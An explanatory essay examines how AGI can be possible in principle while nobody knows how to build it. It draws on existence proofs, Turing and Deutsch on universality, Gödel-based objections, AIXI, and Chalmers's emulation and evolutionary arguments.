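# Believing that artificial general intelligence is possible without knowing how to build it

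## The two claims and what each one says

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program matches them at only one. Many AI researchers believe that people can build such a machine and that nobody yet knows how. There are several kinds of grounds for the first belief even if the second is true. Some are much better than others, and how good they are depends on what "possible" and "know how" mean.

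The *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), states both claims within three sentences of each other. They appear at the end of a chapter on embodied AI (AI that acts in the world through a body, such as a robot's), which Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia chaired. The report says that researchers are "not yet able" to build an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though they may have "some (or most?) of the building blocks". It also says that so far "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to building one.

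Both claims are worded cautiously. "Seem" and "so far" mean only that nobody has found an obstacle, which is weaker than having a positive reason to think there is none. "Not yet able", taken alone, could mean that engineers have a design but lack the money to build it. That reading is unlikely, because the panel asks whether current techniques can train an embodied agent from end to end and whether progress needs a new synthesis of AI and control theory, which engineers with a finished design would not have to ask.

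The panel was also writing about something harder than AGI in the usual sense, since a robot has to cope with the physical world as well as think. If nothing prevents us from building a robot with human-level performance, then nothing prevents us from building a machine that does only the cognitive part. But people who don't know how to build the robot might still know how to build the thinking machine.

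### How the definition moves both claims

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived, is near or is possible at all to people using different definitions "without marking the difference". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual sense fairly exactly, as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapts psychological tests for humans to score AI systems. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with a severe deficit in storing long-term memories. Both models now have successors, so the scores are dated. The definition is still compatible with both claims, because people meet the standard and a machine can fall measurably short of it.

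The first claim may be false under a wider definition of AGI. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, including every computable one. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that no machine with finite resources could be strong across all of these environments, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, which weakens the objection somewhat. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, AGI in this sense is impossible, which would explain why nobody knows how to build it.

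A looser definition makes the second claim false instead. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. If he is right, AGI is obviously possible, and several companies know how to make it. Two pioneers of AGI research whom Musser also interviewed disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet, and Ben Goertzel finds that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, still lacks a creative spark. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level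 AGI.

Part of this dispute is about the word "general" and doesn't affect either claim. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, holds that human intelligence is specialised. Hassabis replied, in an exchange reported by The Decoder, that the brain's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis is talking about unlimited resources and his critics about limited ones. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that current systems "don't come close" to the intelligence of animals and humans, at least in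 planning and in understanding the physical world.

### Four statements

"AGI is possible, but nobody knows how to build it" combines several statements. AGI is *possible in principle* if no law of physics or mathematics rules it out. It is *findable* if people could discover a method for building it with time, data and computing power they can obtain. There is a *known method* if someone can now state a procedure that would produce AGI with attainable resources. AGI is *understood* if someone can explain why it works.

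The first three form a chain. If someone already has a method, people can discover one, so a known method implies findability. If people can discover a method that would really produce the machine, the laws of nature must allow the machine, so findability implies possibility.

These implications don't hold in reverse. The method for every invention was findable but unknown the day before somebody worked it out. Something could also be possible but not findable, though this case is less familiar. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a speculation suggested by the mathematician Gil Kalai. There might exist an efficient program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, while finding that program takes exponential resources, meaning that the resources needed multiply with each step up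 in the size of the problem. A computer could then imitate a person well, but perhaps only by running a program that no human could ever write. Nobody has shown that this is our situation, but the inference from "possible" to "findable" fails as long as the situation is conceivable.

The claim that nobody knows how to build AGI contradicts only the strongest statement in the chain. It is consistent with AGI being ten years of ordinary work away, possible but forever out of reach, or impossible. Adding that AGI is possible rules out only the last of these. Many people who say that AGI is possible clearly also mean that somebody will build it, and for that they need evidence that people can find a way to do so.

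People can understand how something works without knowing how to make it, and they can make something without understanding how it works. Physicists can explain why the Sun shines, but no one has a method for making a star. Engineers produce today's AI systems by training, which automatically adjusts a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors on data. An engineer can specify every step of that process without being able to explain why the resulting network behaves as it does.

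Mathematics now has a similar case. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed on 20 November 2026 to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. One team compressed it to about 76,000 lines and called it correct, but translating it into ordinary mathematical form may take a while. The claim could still fail, but people can evidently have good reason to accept a result before they can follow the reasoning behind it.

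"Nobody knows how" can mean that there is no known method for building the system, or that nobody understands how the resulting system works. A speaker who moves from one meaning to the other is making a different claim.

### Proofs that something exists

An existence proof is evidence that a thing can exist, and it need not show how to make one. The evidence can be an example of the thing or, in mathematics, an argument. Mathematicians call a proof non-constructive if it establishes that an object exists without producing one.

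Aaronson gives an example from prime numbers, the whole numbers above one that are divisible only by one and themselves. The largest known prime is 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. GIMPS (2024), a volunteer project that searches for large primes, announced it in October 2024, and it was still first in Prime Pages' *The Largest Known Primes* in July 2026. (Aaronson used the 2011 record, which has since dropped to seventh place.) Nobody would say that *the first prime larger than that one* is known, although it certainly exists and a program is sure to find it. There are infinitely many primes, so the description picks out exactly one number. The program tests each larger number in turn. Chebyshev proved that there is a prime between any number above one and its double, so the program must stop, and one can calculate a limit on its running time in advance.

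Most mathematicians would accept a number of the form 2^*k* − 1 as a known prime, given a proof, even if it had too many digits for any computer to store. Knowing a prime therefore doesn't require a printout of its digits. According to Aaronson, it requires an efficient algorithm that provably produces them. We have an algorithm that turns *k* into the digits of 2^*k* − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but we have no similarly efficient algorithm that *provably* produces the next prime after it.

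"Provably" matters here because the next prime after the current record is probably close, relative to its size, but nobody can prove it. Primes of that size lie about 94 million apart on average, by the standard formula for their density. Aaronson notes that even if one assumes the Riemann hypothesis, the best limit anyone can derive on the gap after an *n*-digit prime is around *n* × 2^(*n*/2), which is far too large to be useful for a number this long. Cramér's conjecture, which is stronger, puts the limit at about *n*². If someone proved it, the next prime would count as known by Aaronson's criterion before anybody had computed its digits.

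AI researchers could be in the same position. Some of them propose to reach AGI by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters with broadly the same training method. They can already describe this procedure, and it may work at a price someone can pay, but they may have no way to show that beforehand. It is unclear whether a working procedure counts as a "known method" when nobody can yet tell that it works, and much of the present disagreement over whether anyone knows how to build AGI depends on this question.

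The board game Hex is a purer case because the proof involves no search. Two players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell of a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. One tries to join the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain, and the other tries to join left to right. In the late 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win on a board with equal sides. His argument is now called strategy-stealing.

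1. Hex cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player. The game is also finite and hides nothing from either side, so one of the two players must have a strategy that wins against any opposition.
2. Suppose that it is the second player. The first player can then put down a stone anywhere, pretend that it is not there, and play on as though she were second, using the second player's winning strategy with the directions swapped.
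3. If that strategy ever calls for the cell where her spare stone already lies, she puts a new stone anywhere else and treats that one as the spare. An extra stone of one's own never does harm in Hex.
4. She therefore wins. But the second player was supposed to win against any opposition, and both cannot win. The supposition is false, and the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

A player who has followed every step of this argument knows that she can win from the opening position, but not where to put her first stone. Computers have found the winning play on small boards by search. The same search would eventually succeed on a large board, but it would take more computation than anyone can carry out, and nobody has written down a complete winning strategy for one.

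The examples of the prime and the game show that someone can be certain a thing exists, describe it exactly and still have no practical way to produce it. A researcher can therefore say that AGI is possible and that nobody knows how to build it without contradicting herself. She may still be wrong about either claim, and how well the evidence supports each one is a separate question. The examples don't show that AGI is possible. In both, the thing's existence follows from premises that no mathematician disputes. AGI has no proof of that standing, although the physicist David Deutsch has argued from the theory of computation that it must be possible.

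## Arguments from the theory of computation

Deutsch's argument depends on Alan Turing's discovery, made before anyone had built an electronic computer, that a single machine can do the work of every other computing machine.

### The universal computer

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine modelled on a clerk who does sums on squared paper. The machine has a tape divided into squares, scans one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. For each condition and each symbol on the scanned square, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the condition to enter.

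Turing's first example machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever on alternate squares, using only four rules. He then turned the rules into a number. In his code, the first rule is 3133253117. The 31 stands for condition 1, 3 for a blank square, 32 for writing a 0, 5 for moving right, 311 for going to condition 2, and 7 for the end of the rule. The four rules in a row make a 47-digit number, and anyone who knows the code can rebuild the machine from it.

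If a machine can be described by a number, another machine can take that number as input. Turing wrote out the rules of a machine, now called a universal computer, that takes any such description on its tape and prints whatever the described machine would print. It keeps a record of the described machine's tape, position and state, and at each step it looks up the rule that applies and writes out the next record. The existence of a universal computer is a theorem, and an ordinary laptop is a universal computer except that its memory is limited.

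In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine of this kind can do certain exactly defined tasks. For example, no machine can work out, for every machine description it might receive, whether the machine described will keep printing digits forever or get stuck. Even a universal computer therefore can't do everything, and anyone who argues that a computer can do whatever a brain does needs a reason to think that the brain's work doesn't include such tasks.

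### From the brain to a program

The argument that AGI is possible has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical workings produce intelligent behaviour.
2. A computation can reproduce what any physical system does, to whatever accuracy one asks for.
3. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory.
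4. Therefore some program would make a universal computer behave as intelligently as a brain.

Few scientists dispute the first premise, which rests on ordinary evidence about brains. The third premise is a theorem if "any computation" means anything that one of Turing's machines can do. If it means anything a person would naturally call a computation, it is the Church–Turing thesis, named also for the logician Alonzo Church, who had reached an equivalent definition by a different route. Turing admitted that every argument for the thesis had to appeal to intuition and was "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He argued that a clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter.

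The second premise is the doubtful one, and Turing's 1936 arguments don't support it. They are about a clerk who calculates by fixed rules, and it isn't obvious that brain tissue follows such rules when a person has an idea.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) supplied the missing premise. He replaced the vague phrase about what people would naturally regard as computable with the physical claim that some universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that anyone could make with finite means. Physicists now call this the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. He also described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any real system whose states quantum theory can describe with a finite number of dimensions.

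Deutsch held that the principle is empirical. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute, because it doesn't specify how to measure energy. Likewise, nobody could check that every one of the infinitely many possible programs fails to simulate a given object. But physicists would have to give the principle up if they found a well-tested theory that contradicts it. Such a theory might predict a device that solves, in a fixed time, a problem that no Turing machine can solve, and Deutsch saw nothing illogical in that. In his view, calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

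So the paper showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. Deutsch wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better, though he found the little they knew encouraging. For example, if the accepted theory of black holes is right, a region with a finite surface has only a finite number of distinguishable states. Participants in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, quote him as writing in 2012 that universality had been a guess until the 1980s, "when I proved it". This was less careful than his earlier statement, because the proof assumes that quantum theory describes the physical process in question. That assumption is reasonable for the brain, since nobody has found a process there that quantum theory fails to cover.

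*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, raises a different doubt, that Deutsch proved his result for a broader notion of computation than Turing's. This makes little difference to whether AGI is possible in principle. Aaronson notes that quantum and classical computers can compute the same functions, with running times that differ by at most an exponential factor. If the brain used quantum computation, an ordinary computer could still do the same work, but perhaps too slowly to be practical. Deutsch and most of his colleagues think it unlikely that the brain uses quantum computation.

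A further difficulty is that no Turing machine can simulate a classical system exactly, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and the system therefore has more possible states than there are programs. Turing answered a version of this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His example is a continuous device that, when asked for the value of π, usually gives 3.14 and sometimes 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer can't predict which answer the device will give next, but it can choose among the same answers at random in the same proportions, and a questioner would find the two very hard to tell apart. This is enough for AGI, because building an intelligent machine doesn't require predicting what a particular person will say next.

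A critic can still reject the second premise. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, points out that a physical law can determine what happens next even if no program can compute it, so believing in orderly physical laws doesn't require believing that they are computable. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that Deutsch's principle holds for systems as complex as the brain. The premise is a conjecture, but it has good support from physics. Rejecting it requires supposing that the brain does something uncomputable, which no accepted physical theory implies.

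### Deutsch's essay of 2012

Deutsch later stated both claims bluntly in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He wrote that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

Deutsch blamed bad philosophy. In his view, people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. Programmers who don't understand this can't say what their program is supposed to do. They can't solve the problem by listing acceptable outputs either. In Deutsch's example, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, a program has to explain dark matter, and anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already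 have done the creative work.

Ben Goertzel replied the same month in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI is possible but denied that it needs a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed weak hardware, scant funding and one gap in knowledge, the difficulty of integrating many components into a system whose behaviour depends sensitively on each of them.

Universality does not help settle this disagreement. It implies that the program exists, and that could be true whether the obstacle to writing it is a missing idea, a lack of money or many small engineering problems.

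Deutsch offered a reason for thinking that the answer is short. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he argued, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore thought it plausible that a single idea stood in the way, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". One participant in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out a flaw in this argument. If intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the difference between the species is small, but a programmer who starts from nothing has to supply all four.

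In the same discussion, one participant objected that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter at random and test them against the data, which would be slow but not impossible. Another compared this to proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. The first insisted that "Creativity is just search", and the reply was "Correct, but not helpful". Both were right, because a procedure that would work with unlimited time doesn't give a programmer a design for a machine.

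Deutsch's claim that there has been no progress has held up less well than the rest of his argument. Companies have since built systems by using data and rewards to shape behaviour, an approach he thought was as futile as curing infections by balancing bodily humours. He could answer that these systems are not AGI in his sense, which requires the ability to create explanations. But it would be hard to argue today that nobody has learned anything relevant since Turing.

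### What the founders claimed

The founders of the field had combined the two claims long before Deutsch, usually with more caution. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated a nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of its exciting inputs are on and no inhibiting input is. A cell with two exciting inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, or "or" if it needs only one. With inhibition for "not", a network of such cells can express any statement of elementary logic. McCulloch and Pitts added that a network equipped with a tape could compute exactly what Turing's machines can.

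That result is about idealised cells. Real neurons also vary in their timing and respond to chemistry, so the mathematics alone can't show that a brain is such a network. The result does show that very simple parts are enough, if someone knows how to connect them.

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann took McCulloch and Pitts to have proved that a suitable finite network can realise any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. He then asked whether anyone can give such a description. It is easy to explain how to recognise a triangle, but people also recognise triangles that are crooked, half drawn or merely suggested by shading, and a full account of visual resemblance might never end. Von Neumann thought the simplest complete description of what the visual brain does might be its own wiring. If so, the theorem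 would still be true but of little use to an engineer.

Much of Turing's 1950 paper, which is often read as an argument that machines can think, consists of replies to people who say they can't. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable" digital computers that would do well in his imitation game, the conversation test now named after him. He used universality to reduce this to the question of whether one computer could do well, given enough memory, enough speed and a suitable program. Near the end he conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that if he had, he wouldn't have taken such trouble over the objections.

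Turing thought the main thing lacking was the programming. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He found that unattractive, so he suggested building a simpler machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. He was also willing to call something a machine even if its engineers had built it by experiment and couldn't satisfactorily describe how it worked. He therefore didn't expect that someone who had a method would also understand the result.

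In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon based their plans on the "conjecture" that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They suspected that existing computers were too slow and had too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They still expected to make a significant advance in one summer.

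Unlike Deutsch's principle, the conjecture also requires that people can describe, feature by feature, what a brain does. A brain could be fully computable even if no one ever managed to describe it this way. The Dartmouth group needed the description because in 1955 they expected to write much of the program themselves.

### A table of every conversation

An argument by Aaronson reaches the same conclusion with almost no physics. He starts from the fact that people judge one another to be conscious after a short exchange, sometimes of a few seconds. He allows 10^20 bits of conversation, far more than two people would ever need. If a table listed every possible conversation up to that length, along with the reply a particular person would give next, a program could converse exactly as that person does just by looking up each reply.

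The table is finite because there are only finitely many strings of 10^20 bits or fewer, and any finite table can be part of a program. So a program that passes the Turing test exists. Aaronson concludes that if something fundamental prevents computers from passing, it isn't a limit on what is computable.

The table is too large to build, so this argument is of little help to anyone trying to build such a machine. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. Four hundred bits, or about fifty typed characters, allow roughly 10^120 conversations, and Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. By that estimate, the table would be too big for the universe if the conversations were even slightly longer. For conversations of the full length, the number of entries would have about thirty billion billion digits.

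Filling in the table would be harder than storing it. Whoever filled it in would need to know what an intelligent person would say in every possible situation, and nobody knows how to compute that. Like Nash's proof about Hex, the argument is non-constructive.

The physicist Roger Penrose, who denies that computation can explain human understanding, replied that this sort of machine would get things right only by an absurdly improbable accident. Aaronson thinks Penrose concedes too much. Penrose had set out to find something that people can do and computers can't, but his reply allows that a computer might do it without really understanding. Aaronson thinks a better reply would be that every program able to pass the test must be about as inefficient as the table, needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If that were true, no computer that fits in the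 universe could imitate a person. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim, and he doubts that mathematicians could currently prove it even if it were true. Anyone who thinks the brain, with its 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections, is itself an efficient computer will expect the claim to be false.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's main argument was that human mathematicians do something no program can do. The philosopher John Lucas had published a version of this argument in 1961. It relies on the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any system F of mechanical rules for proving statements of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proves only truths, it can't prove G, because proving G would make G false. G is therefore true, since F can't prove it.

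Lucas and Penrose argued that a mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine that works by the rules of F can never prove G, so the mathematician is not that machine. They applied the same argument to every other machine and concluded that the human mind is not a computer program.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that F proves only truths. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is reliable, G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is reliable. Savelyev illustrates this with an imagined exchange. An experimenter gives a mathematician a description of a machine and tells him that it computes everything he will ever assert. The mathematician answers that he is reliable, so the machine must be too, and its Gödel statement must be true. The experimenter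 then asks whether he asserts that statement. He can't, because to know that the machine is reliable he would have to know that it really does compute his assertions, and he has only the experimenter's word for that.

Aaronson collects other replies. Nobody has to build a computer that never makes a mistake, and the theorem doesn't apply to the statements of a computer that is allowed to make mistakes, as people do. Human mathematicians, who are supposed to be able to see that a system is consistent, have been wrong about this. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, published a system that turned out to contradict itself. A programmer could also make a computer print that it believes F to be consistent, along with plausible answers to questions about why. A critic who replies that this wouldn't be genuine insight is no longer arguing about what machines can do.

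Turing anticipated much of this. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. In 1950 he wrote that Gödel's theorem limits any particular machine, but that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

Savelyev tries to repair the argument with a weaker assumption. He claims to prove, without using Gödel's theorem, that at least one person cannot be both computable by a Turing machine and reliable in a certain restricted sense. Even if the proof is correct, a reader can accept it and reject the assumption that the person is reliable in that sense. He also says his result doesn't contradict Turing's expectation that a machine could fool any given judge for any given length of time. His conclusion would matter to physics and biology, but it wouldn't rule out AGI in the usual sense.

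Penrose took the argument as evidence for undiscovered physics in the brain. If he were right, the second premise of the argument for AGI would be false, and no digital computer could do everything a mathematician does. But a machine that used the same physics might be able to, so this would not make AGI impossible in principle.

### Methods for a computer without limits

For some tasks, researchers can prove that a program exists and also write one that would work given unlimited time and memory. For example, it is easy to write a program that goes through every string of up to 1,000 symbols and checks whether it is a valid proof of a given mathematical statement. Even with only two possible symbols, there are 2^1000 strings of the full length, or about 10^301, and Aaronson observes that the stars would be long gone before the search ended. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked whether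 a much faster procedure might find such proofs. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

A complete method for playing perfect chess existed in 1950, but it was too slow to use. The method is to follow every possible line of play to its end and work backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated that there are about a thousand possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black, and that a typical game lasts forty such pairs, which gives 10^120 games. At a million games a second, the search would take around 10^106 years.

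Shannon also sketched a practical alternative, in which the computer looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula based on material, mobility and pawn structure. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used a much-refined version of that idea to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or tens of billions in a three-minute move, which is a tiny fraction of 10^120. Deep Blue won without coming close to the perfect method. Nobody yet knows whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win or a draw.

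Chess gives some encouragement to people who hope to build AGI, because programs could play very well without the hopeless amount of computation that perfect play would require. But Shannon had advantages that they lack. The rules of chess fit on a page, it is always clear who won a game, and he could say in 1950 roughly what a practical program should do.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, has proposed something like the perfect chess method for intelligence in general. He introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again, without knowing in advance what sort of world it is in. It gives every possible plan *p* a score:

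score(*p*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*)

A plan *p* here specifies what to do after anything that might happen. The sum runs over every program *q* that fits what the agent has observed so far, each a hypothesis about how the world works. Each extra bit in a program's length, ℓ(*q*), halves its weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that the plan would collect, up to some fixed time, if the world worked as *q* describes. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, observes the result, drops the programs that the result contradicts, and calculates again.

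Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer. If the longer program's weight is counted as 1, a plan that would earn a reward of 3 in the simpler world and nothing in the other scores 4 × 3 + 0 = 12. A plan that would earn 2 in the simpler world and 5 in the other scores 4 × 2 + 5 = 13. AIXI prefers the second plan, giving up a little reward in the likelier world because the other world is still a serious possibility.

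By construction, AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, but no computer can run it. To find the programs that fit AIXI's observations, a computer would have to determine which programs will ever produce an output. That problem is closely related to one that Turing proved no machine can solve in general. Hutter therefore defined a restricted version that considers only programs up to a length *l* and runs each for a time *t*. This version is computable, but each action takes a time of about *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, 2^*l* is again about 10^301.

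*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes a version of AIXI that can be run. It replaces the set of all programs with a small family of statistical models, and the search through all plans with random sampling. Without being given the rules, the agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. These results are impressive for one general procedure but a long way from AGI.

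AIXI also might not be intelligent even with unlimited computing power. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Hutter's theory allows any universal language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of language can make the agent perform very badly. In one of their constructions, the language has a very short program for a world in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward for ever. The agent then keeps to the routine and never finds out that the danger is imaginary.

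Deutsch would object to the whole approach, since AIXI derives its actions from observations and rewards, and he thinks explanations don't come from these. Its defenders can answer that the programs *q* already include every explanatory theory a computer can run. If they are right, researchers know in outline what an AGI should compute but lack a practical way to compute it, whereas if Deutsch is right, researchers don't yet know what to compute.

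## The brain and evolution as working examples

The human brain is a general intelligence that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. AIXI and the table of every conversation would need more time or memory than the universe can supply, but the brain doesn't. Whatever makes the brain intelligent, it works in a physical object of modest size.

The simplest argument from this fact to AGI is based on the premise that a brain's intelligence comes from how its parts are arranged and interact. Another object with the same arrangement would then be intelligent too, the extreme case being an atom-by-atom copy of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, expect that such a copy would behave and think as the original did, though they doubt that anyone would need so much detail. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that a brain depends on something besides its matter.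 The argument doesn't need the disputed premise that a computation can reproduce what any physical system does, so it would still hold even if Penrose were right about the brain.

The brain is therefore better evidence than the theory of computation that AGI is possible in principle, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can find a way to build it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observes that biological reproduction is already a standard method of creating human-level intelligence. Parents can use it without knowing how a brain works, but it only produces more people.

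### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers defended the stronger claim that people will build AI, by which he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument starts from the brain.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

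In this argument, emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner would behave. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers can't count a failure to find the method as a defeater, because people who never find it never had the capacity. If every obstacle counted, the argument would trivially conclude that there will be AI unless something prevents it. Defeaters still matter for prediction, and Prinz (2013), discussing Chalmers's further claim that superintelligence would follow, pointed out that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

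The claim that the brain is a machine assumes that it consists of parts that obey laws, as other organs seem to. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours this but doesn't consider it entirely settled. The claim could be false if a non-physical mind acted on the brain in ways that nobody could reproduce. The claim that an emulation would be AI is close to true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He therefore sets aside an objection from another philosopher, John Searle, that an emulation might behave like a person but understand nothing.

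The argument is most likely to fail at the claim that people will acquire the capacity to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports this claim by saying that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines. If the first reason is correct, an emulation is possible in principle but might still be too expensive for anyone to build. The second reason is an extrapolation from progress so far.

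Chalmers's argument doesn't require the emulation to run on a digital computer, so he can answer both Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. If brains work more like neural networks, engineers may be able to build machines that work that way too.

The evolutionary argument is shorter.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
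2. If evolution did that, we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The reasoning is that evolution has neither intelligence nor foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Chalmers added that evolution did so mechanically and without a miracle, to exclude extraordinary luck as well as divine help. The opening premise therefore claims much more than the biological fact that humans evolved.

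Chalmers also wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. He nonetheless put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He conceded that every approach so far had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failure of reasonable predictions should change people's beliefs. He could still be fairly confident because neither of his arguments depends on anyone having found the algorithms.

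### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure in enough detail that a computer running the copy behaves as the brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in 2007, divides the work into three steps.

1. *Scan.* Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
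2. *Translate.* Software corrects distortions in the images and traces each cell from one slice to the next. It locates the synapses, which are the junctions where one cell signals to another, identifies the types of cell and estimates how strongly each connection acts. The result is a database of parts, along with mathematical rules for how each part changes.
3. *Simulate.* A computer applies the rules to the whole database moment by moment, while exchanging signals with a simulated body and surroundings.

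Engineers emulating a brain would need to know how a synapse responds to a signal, but not why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or what intelligence is. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic activity that might bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the cells, a correct simulation of the cells will produce it, even if nobody knew that it mattered. Deutsch complains that programmers can't say what creativity is, but they wouldn't need to in order to emulate a brain. They would know how to make the emulation, though people might understand it no better than they understand the original brain.

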